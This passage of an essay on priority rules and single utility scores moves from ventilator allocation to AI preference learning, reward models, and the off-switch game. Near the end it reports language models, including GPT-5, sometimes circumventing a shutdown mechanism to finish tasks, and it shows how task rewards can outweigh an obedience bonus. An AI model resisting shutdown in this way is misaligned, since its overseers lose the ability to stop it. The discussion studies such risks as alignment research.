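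Because the formula is public, the directors could work out who would lose when the board adjusted it. They would have had much more trouble proving this under tiers or a doctor's discretion. This is a reply to a critic of single numbers, who could say that the board quietly changed whose life comes first by adjusting a formula.

### Setting shares aside

In *Fair Allocation of Vaccines, Ventilators and Antiviral Treatments* (2024), the economists Parag Pathak, Tayfun Sönmez, Utku Ünver and Bumin Yenmez object that tier and point systems both use one priority order for every unit. They argue that this restricts officials rationing care in a pandemic, who tend to drop an ethical value when the order can't accommodate it.

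Suppose the hospital wants to help Asha, who is the closest to death of the six patients, and Elsie, who is the most likely to survive. If the score counts only the chance of dying without a ventilator and the chance of surviving with one, no weights put both of them ahead of Dev. Asha and Elsie average 67.5 per cent on the first and 62.5 per cent on the second. Dev has 70 and 80 per cent, so his score is higher than their average and therefore higher than at least one of theirs.

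Suppose the hospital also wants to help some nurses. A 40-point bonus would lift Farid from 120 to 160, ahead of Dev, but it would lift every other nurse too. If one more nurse in Farid's condition arrived, the three nurses would take all three ventilators. In its 2015 ventilator guidelines, a New York state task force rejected priority for health workers partly because they might leave no ventilators for anyone else. With one list, the hospital can't easily favour only the first one or two nurses.

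Pathak and his colleagues propose dividing the supply into categories, each with its own priority order. Reserving one ventilator for nurses helps one nurse and leaves the other two ventilators for other purposes, however many nurses fall ill. India uses the same approach to reserve government jobs and university places for disadvantaged groups, and *Overlapping Reserves without a Common Priority* (2026) applies the theory to school places in Chile.

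*Minimalist Market Design* (2024), an account from inside the team that designed the reserve systems, says that officials and medical experts adopted them for vaccines and therapies during the Covid pandemic. California used the same basic method in March 2021, when it set aside 40 per cent of its vaccine doses for its most disadvantaged neighbourhoods. Reserves suit vaccines because a state has many doses to divide. A hospital with one free ventilator can't divide it between nurses and other categories of patient, so it would have to give each category a turn as ventilators became free.

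### Whether reserves avoid exchange rates

Defenders of a single number can reply that somebody has to set the size of each reserve, and that doing so implicitly sets an exchange rate. If the hospital reassigned the ventilator for patients with the best prospects to urgent cases, Asha and Bruno would get the two urgent-case ventilators, Elsie would get the nurses' ventilator, and Farid would lose his place to Bruno. An official who rejects that change has put Farid's treatment ahead of Bruno's, even if she never compared the two.

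The order in which the hospital fills the reserves also matters, though few members of the public would guess how much. In the original example, Elsie took the ventilator for the best prospects, so the nurses' ventilator went to Farid. If the hospital filled the nurses' ventilator second, choosing the nurse who would gain most, Elsie would take it and the last one would go to Dev. The shares would be the same, but Dev would be treated instead of Farid, and the hospital would save 1.10 people on average instead of 0.80.

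The reply is right that reserves involve trade-offs, but they don't set a fixed exchange rate between patients, because who gains and who loses changes with the queue. On a day with no sick nurses, reserving a ventilator for nurses deprives no one if the hospital releases it to other patients. On another day, it might go to a nurse who gains little while someone like Dev dies. Defenders of points will call that inconsistent, but defenders of reserves can answer that the hospital cares about the mix of people it treats, so the value of helping one nurse reasonably depends on whether it has already helped another.

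That answer is persuasive, but a planner could accept it and still give each possible group of patients a single number. The planner would count the second nurse for less than the first, as Leila did with later children. Pathak and his colleagues have a good argument against scoring patients one at a time and working down the list. They don't argue that the groups themselves are unranked, and they don't need to.

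### Drawing lots

If the accepted criteria leave two patients unranked, the hospital can draw lots. John Broome has argued that when people have equal claims to something that can't be divided, a lottery is fair because it gives each an equal chance. A lottery also makes it clear that the criteria didn't decide between the patients, and it gives no advantage to a patient whose doctor is well connected.

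The lung score leaves almost no room for lotteries. OPTN calculates it to four decimal places and settles any remaining tie by time on the list. A ten-thousandth of a point corresponds to about ten minutes of expected survival after a transplant, which is more precise than any doctor can forecast. Such a small difference would be as good a tie-breaker as a coin toss if forecasting errors were random, but the errors may consistently disadvantage the same kind of patient. If the formula slightly underrated people of a certain height, for example, they would lose every close case instead of winning half, as they would in a lottery.

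A hospital saves fewer lives if it holds a lottery among patients it could have ranked. Suppose only one ventilator is free, and the hospital ranks one patient above another only if the first is ahead on both the risk of death and the chance of survival. Bruno then ranks above Clara, and Dev above Farid, but the other 13 pairs are unranked. A lottery among Asha, Bruno, Dev and Elsie would save 0.375 lives on average, compared with 0.5 if the ventilator went to Dev, a difference of about one life over eight such lotteries.

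Sen's method of allowing a range of weights reduces this loss. If officials agree that the risk of death should have between 40 per cent and two thirds of the weight, Bruno ranks above Asha and Dev above Elsie throughout the range. Only Bruno and Dev remain in the draw, and the hospital would lose about one life in 20 draws. A defender of points would still object to that loss. Defenders of the draw must answer that some people reasonably think Bruno's greater danger gives him the better claim, and that officials have no agreed ground for overruling them.

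Officials can give some patients in a draw better odds than others. In 2020, hospitals in Pittsburgh used a weighted lottery for the antiviral drug remdesivir that favoured essential workers and people from deprived neighbourhoods. This avoids a sharp line between patients who enter the draw and patients who don't, but someone still has to choose the odds, which raises the same dispute about exchange rates.

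The hospital should draw once and keep to the result, whatever the odds. Nadia lost her bonus by settling the same question twice. If the hospital drew again each morning, it could move the ventilator from Bruno to Dev and back, and both might die.

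## Decision systems that learn from people's choices

The lung committee set its weights by hand. A programmer can instead show people pairs of options, record their choices, and have a program work out the weights. Many AI systems learn what people want in this way. pjeby had autonomous systems in mind when he warned against reducing preferences to one utility, so this is where his argument is most likely to apply.

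### From choices to scores

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) explain how developers train chatbots on people's choices. A language model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a program that gives any answer a single score. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The person usually has to pick one answer even if she can't rank the two.

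To fit a reward model, developers need an assumption about how scores lead to choices. The most common one, according to Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, is that people tend to choose the option with the higher utility but sometimes choose another. If A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the chance that someone chooses A is

P(A) = 1/(1 + e^(−β[r(A) − r(B)]))

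where β measures how reliably people choose the higher score. If β is 0, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they hardly ever slip. With β set to 1, equal scores give A a 50 per cent chance, a lead of 1 gives it 73 per cent, and a lead of 2.2 gives it 90 per cent. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most likely.

Suppose 100 people share Maria's preferences about Saturday evening. When they choose between the front row and the back row, 90 choose the front row and ten press the wrong button. When they choose between the dinner and either seat, they split evenly. No set of scores fits all three results, because the dinner would need the same score as both seats, while the front row would need a higher score than the back row. The best fit gives the front row about 0.58, the dinner 0 and the back row −0.58. From these scores, we would predict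 that 64 per cent of people choose the front row over the dinner and 64 per cent choose the dinner over the back row. The original choices show that a better seat made no difference to how people split between the seat and the dinner, which is Raz's pattern, but this can't be seen from the scores.

A score also leaves out people's reasons for their choices. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who puts career before relationships. This person's choices look the same whether the cause is ambition or social pressure.

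Reducing preferences to a single number matters little when people are judging which of two summaries contains fewer mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that reward models suit narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values against one another. The harder cases are those where many people would say "I can't choose" if given the chance. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, notes that some systems allow this answer. The designers of these systems then either treat it as containing no information and drop it, or take it to mean that the two options are about equally good and count it as half a vote for each.

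### Letting people toss a coin

*Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) tested both treatments with a survey about kidneys. Participants answered 15 questions about which of two patients should get the only available kidney, knowing each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. One group of 62 could choose to toss a coin instead, while another group of 60 had to pick a patient. For each question, the researchers identified the patient with more votes, then added up the votes over all the questions.

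| | Votes for the more popular patient | Votes for the other patient | Share for the more popular patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 751 | 149 | 83% |
| Could toss a coin, tosses dropped | 581 | 74 | 89% |
| Could toss a coin, tosses split | 718.5 | 211.5 | 77% |

People who could toss a coin did so in 275 of their 930 answers, about 30 per cent. Compared with the forced vote, dropping those answers makes the more popular patients look more popular, and splitting them makes those patients look less popular. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01), but that may overstate their certainty because each person gave 15 answers, which are unlikely to be independent.

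Assuming the two groups were otherwise alike, the people who asked for a coin flip would have picked the more popular patient about 71 per cent of the time if forced to choose. Many of them therefore probably leaned one way. A defender of the single utility number can say that they had a ranking and were reluctant to act on it. A critic can reply that forcing people to choose turns a slight leaning into a full vote.

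McElfresh and colleagues asked people which of two patients should get a kidney. In one pair, the patients were identical except that one had three alcoholic drinks a week and the other had four. People who had to choose overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, while most people who could toss a coin did so. Suppose 90 per cent of the forced votes went to the lighter drinker. A reward model fitted to those votes would put the two patients 2.2 points apart, the same gap as if 90 per cent had favoured a patient who was decades younger. The people who preferred a coin presumably knew which patient drank less, but they may have thought that one drink a week shouldn't decide who gets a kidney.

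A utility function can't fully represent that view. Someone might toss a coin between a patient who has three drinks and one who has four, between four and five, and so on up to ten, but still prefer the patient who has three to the patient who has ten. If each coin toss meant that the two patients had equal utility, all the patients would have equal utility. These answers fit a partial order that leaves close pairs unranked.

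### Why people ask for the coin

In a second survey, McElfresh and colleagues gave each participant 40 comparisons between patients with randomly generated features. There were again two groups, each with 132 people after exclusions. From the group that could toss a coin, the researchers left out the 26 people who never did. For each of the remaining 106, they fitted several models to 20 answers and tested them on the other 20.

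| When the model predicts a coin toss | People it fitted best | Typical probability it gave to a person's new answers |
|---|---|---|
| The patients have similar utility | 29 | 43% |
| The patients have very different utility | 11 | 41% |
| Both patients have low utility | 8 | 41% |
| Both patients have high utility | 22 | 44% |
| Neither patient is better on every feature | 0 | 39% |

A neural network best fitted 30 of the other 36 people, a standard choice model fitted 5, and random guessing fitted 1. None of the models predicted individuals well, given that guessing among three possible answers gives each one a probability of 33 per cent. The neural network did worse than guessing for the typical person because it had memorised the answers used to fit it.

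All five explanations assume that each person has an underlying utility, so the survey can't show whether some people lack one. The explanation in the last row is the closest to a partial order, and it fit nobody best. That counts against the idea that people leave two patients unranked whenever each is better in some way. But that rule is very strict, like requiring every possible set of weights to agree on which patient ranks higher. McElfresh and colleagues did not test a narrower range of weights, which would leave mainly close pairs unranked. Such a model might fit some of the 29 people in the first row equally well.

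For people who had to choose, the first two models each gave a typical new answer a probability of about 63 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for the standard model. McElfresh and colleagues take this as a sign that people may want a coin toss even when they can't ask for one. But those two models fitted equally well despite making opposite assumptions about when people want a coin toss, so a researcher who has only forced choices has little chance of working out which choices people would have preferred not to make.

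### How people explain their choices

Asking people to explain their answers gives better evidence of the reasons behind them. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 people in the United States about who should get a kidney. Most thought giving each patient feature a weight came closest to how they decided, but they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much. Four participants changed an earlier opinion during the interviews, and six expressed uncertainty about their judgments.

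Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or similar rules. One cared whether a patient had children but not how many. This is inconsistent with a weighted sum, but a single utility could represent it by giving the same credit for one or more children.

Another participant looked first at the years of life a patient would gain, and considered dependents only if the years were close. That rule causes more trouble. Suppose "close" means within three years:

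| Patient | Years gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| Gita | 10 | 2 |
| Hugo | 12 | 1 |
| Ines's neighbour, Jo | 14 | 0 |

Gita beats Hugo because their years are close and she has more dependents, and Hugo beats Jo for the same reason. But Jo beats Gita because the four-year gap between them is too large to ignore. These preferences form a cycle, so neither a utility function nor a partial order can represent them. A defender of using a single utility number would call the cycle a mistake and be glad that fitting a score removes it.

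A third participant, who had trouble choosing between two patients, said that "in a spot of indecisiveness" they had gone by how long each would live. A record of forced choices would show this as an ordinary preference for the patient who gains more years.

### Four principles that no ranking satisfies

Eckersley argues against total orders in high-stakes systems without relying on surveys. His argument comes from population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that no complete ranking of such outcomes can satisfy certain sets of attractive principles. One of these sets has four:

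- Dominance Addition: making everyone better off and adding people whose lives are worth living does not make an outcome worse.
- Inequality Aversion: for any well-off group, there is some larger, badly off group such that it would be at least as good for everyone in both groups to have the same welfare, at a level in between.
- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
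- Quality: some population of equally and very well-off people is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.

To see the conflict, suppose that lives with a welfare of 3 or less are barely worth living, and that 999 million people are enough for Inequality Aversion to apply.

| World | People and their welfare | Comparison | Principle |
|---|---|---|---|
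| 1 | 1 million at 100 | At least as good as World 4 | Quality |
| 2 | 1 million at 101, 999 million at 1 | At least as good as World 1 | Dominance Addition |
| 3 | 1 billion at 2 | At least as good as World 2 | Inequality Aversion |
| 4 | 1 billion at 3 | Better than World 3 | Egalitarian Dominance |

World 4 is better than World 3, which is at least as good as World 2, which is at least as good as World 1. So World 4 must be better than World 1, but Quality implies that it isn't.

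Eckersley argues that conflicts like those in choosing between a population of a million and one of a billion also arise in smaller decisions. For example, a program that allocates doctors' time and laboratory tests affects how long people live, how well they live and whether they have children.

He adds that learning from people's choices doesn't avoid the problem, because people who hold all four principles will express the conflict in their choices. Suppose that in each of the four comparisons, 90 per cent of people choose the world that the relevant principle favours. Every world then wins one comparison and loses one by the same margin, so the best-fitting reward model gives all four the same score. It would do the same if people had chosen at random, so the scores can't be used to tell strong, conflicting preferences from indifference.

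A partial order can avoid contradicting any of the principles, but Eckersley proves that it must leave at least two of the comparisons open. If it left open only the comparison between Worlds 1 and 4, the other three would still imply that World 4 is better than World 1, which contradicts Quality. If it also left Worlds 2 and 3 unranked, the remaining two comparisons would no longer imply this, and there would be no contradiction.

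Leaving World 1 and World 4 unranked avoids the contradiction, but it omits a judgment that Quality requires, that World 1 is at least as good as World 4. A defender of total orders may reasonably prefer to reject one principle outright, as many philosophers do. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a rejection into a high-stakes system while people disagree about which principle to give up. His theorem can't settle that dispute, since it shows only that the principles conflict.

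### Spreading the doubt over complete rankings

Eckersley also considers a system that assigns probabilities to complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four principles. If p₁ to p₄ are the probabilities that the correct ranking violates each of them, then

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ ≥ 1

so at least one of the probabilities must be 1/4 or more. The system could be 75 per cent confident in each principle, but it couldn't be 80 per cent confident in all four. If it were 90 per cent confident in three of them, it could be at most 30 per cent confident in the fourth. For a cycle of n principles, the same reasoning gives a minimum of 1/n. The bound becomes less demanding as the cycle gets longer, and with 100 principles the system could be 99 per cent confident in each.

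The system can also use probabilities to decide when to ask a person. Eckersley suggests that it should act if its leading option is more likely to be best than the nearest rival by a set margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. If the system is 75 per cent sure that World 1 is better than World 4 and 25 per cent sure of the reverse, the margin is 50 percentage points. It would act if the required margin were 40 points and ask if it were 60. Somebody has to choose the required margin, and a hospital might want a larger one for a decision about surgery than for a decision about meals.

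### When a system has reason to ask

Benavoli and colleagues study this question with the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised. In the game, an assistant has a proposal that may or may not be better for a person than doing nothing. It can carry out the proposal, do nothing, or let her decide. It aims only to do what is best by her utility, which it has to learn from her choices.

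Suppose a program is considering a change to a patient's treatment, which will be worth either 10 or −10 to her. Let p be the chance that the change is good for her, and e the chance that she decides wrongly if asked. The expected values are

Make the change: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10
Do nothing: 0
Ask her: 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e)

Asking is better than making the change when e is less than 1 − p, that is, when the patient is less likely to be wrong than the program. If she never makes mistakes, asking is always at least as good as making the change. If she sometimes makes mistakes and the program is certain of what she wants, asking only gives her a chance to answer wrongly. Benavoli and colleagues prove more general versions of both results.

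Forced choices can make a perfectly rational person seem prone to mistakes. Suppose a patient cares about length of life and comfort but has no fixed exchange rate between them. Treatment X is 6 units better than treatment Y for length of life and 4 units worse for comfort. Each time she has to choose, she gives length of life a weight w and comfort a weight 1 − w, where w varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. She chooses X when 6w is more than 4(1 − w), which happens when w is above 0.4, or about 84 per cent of the time.

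A program that assumes she has one utility will infer that X is better for her, by 1 unit on average, and that she chooses wrongly 16 per cent of the time. If it applies that error rate to similar choices, it will stop consulting her once its own judgment of what is best is more than 84 per cent likely to be right. But she hasn't made a mistake. If X were better for both length of life and comfort, she would choose it every time.

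Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people should be able to say that two options are incomparable, and that the assistant should store several utilities for each person. They prove that, with this design, letting a rational person decide is never worse than having the assistant act or do nothing. This guarantee is limited, because acting without asking may be just as good. They also assume that a person who doesn't prefer the proposal will keep things as they are. That default is sensible for an online refund, one of their examples, but it could be fatal for a patient who needs one of two treatments today.

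### Asking because the program is unsure

A defender of the single number can reply that the program's certainty caused the problem. Benavoli and colleagues themselves prove that an assistant unsure about one complete utility always has good reason to ask a person who makes no mistakes. They also simulated 1,000 people, each with a single utility and a record of 30 error-prone choices. Assistants that used only a best guess of the person's utility never asked, while those that tracked their uncertainty, even roughly, sometimes did. So a designer can get a system to ask for help without giving up the assumption that preferences are complete.

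This reply is largely right, but the two kinds of system may behave differently as they learn. If the patient keeps choosing X 84 per cent of the time, a program that looks for a single fixed utility will estimate her average preference with increasing certainty and keep treating her other choices as mistakes. Eventually it will stop asking her, even though she has never settled the choice.

The defender could improve the program by assuming that her weight changes from day to day. Today's weight would then always be uncertain, so asking her would always have some benefit, though it may be very small. On average, choosing X every time is worth 1 unit more to her than choosing Y, while asking her each day is worth about 1.08 units more. If being asked reduces her utility by more than 0.08 units, the program should choose X without asking. Benavoli and colleagues likewise find that when communication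 itself reduces utility, uncertainty is no longer enough to guarantee that asking is best.

The figure is small because it depends on the net difference between the treatments once length of life is weighed against comfort. The patient may be giving up a great deal of one for a great deal of the other, and she may care very much who makes that choice. A designer can add a value for being consulted, but would have to know that it belongs there, which the choices between X and Y alone would not reveal.

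### An instruction to stop

Benavoli and colleagues want a ranking with no exchange rate in only one case, obeying an order to shut down. They cite an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models, including GPT-5, sometimes got around a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

Suppose a designer gives an assistant 50 points for obeying an order and up to 10 points for each task it completes. The assistant scores higher by obeying if four tasks are left, but with six left it can earn up to 60 points by ignoring the order and completing them. A larger bonus for obeying only raises the number of tasks needed to outweigh it. Benavoli and colleagues therefore propose giving obedience lexical priority, so that tasks matter only when two actions are equally obedient.

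This is a complete ranking, so it doesn't support pjeby's claim about partial orders, though it does support his doubts about weighing everything on one scale. It also has the same weakness as putting lives before any amount of money. Benavoli and colleagues admit that an assistant with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive a car. They think shutdown is easier because the instruction is clear. But if the assistant could never be certain that nobody had told it to stop, it might spend all its time checking.

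### When there is no time to ask

Sometimes nobody can answer the question, or the answer would come too late. Eckersley lists several things a system could do when its ranking doesn't determine which option is better: do nothing, ask for supervision, choose at random, search for a clearly better option, treat the options as equally good, or do research to break the tie. He considers none of them ideal.

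Bruno and Dev, the two patients left in the draw for one ventilator, show how much these responses can differ. The ventilator would raise Bruno's chance of survival from 10 to 50 per cent and Dev's from 30 to 80 per cent.

| Response | Expected survivors |
|---|---|
| Give it to neither | 0.40 |
| Give it to Bruno now | 0.80 |
| Give it to Dev now | 0.90 |
| Toss a coin now | 0.85 |

Giving the ventilator to Bruno is better for him than leaving it idle, and no worse for Dev. A program with a partial order therefore rules out leaving it idle, even if it can't rank the two men, so the objection that a system without a complete ranking would be paralysed is wrong in this case.

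Asking may still lead to more deaths. Suppose a committee needs an hour to decide, and the delay would cut either man's chance of survival on the ventilator by 10 percentage points. The expected number of survivors would then be 0.80 if the committee chose Dev and 0.70 if it chose Bruno. If the program gave the ventilator to Bruno at once, the expected number would also be 0.80. Even someone who cared only about the number of survivors would do at least as well to accept either immediate choice as to wait for the committee.

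The hospital can avoid this by having its committee decide before an emergency that the program should draw lots in such cases, and with what odds. The program could then act at once and record that it had found no ranking. Searching for a better option need not delay treatment either, since the program could look for a second ventilator at another hospital while the first was in use.

The kidney surveys suggest that many people would accept a draw, since respondents often chose one themselves. But the questions were hypothetical, and some respondents may have wanted to avoid responsibility. In the interviews, 17 of the 20 participants urged caution in using AI for these decisions, and several wanted a person to have the final say. One liked the idea of a computer deciding because it would spare people the guilt.

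Requiring a person's approval each time might not satisfy the cautious majority. Eckersley warns that people may be too reluctant to question the programs that advise them. A doctor who has approved the last 200 recommendations without changing one may no longer think about the choice when asked to approve the next. She would have more reason to think if the program interrupted her only for cases it couldn't rank and showed her what each patient stood to lose.
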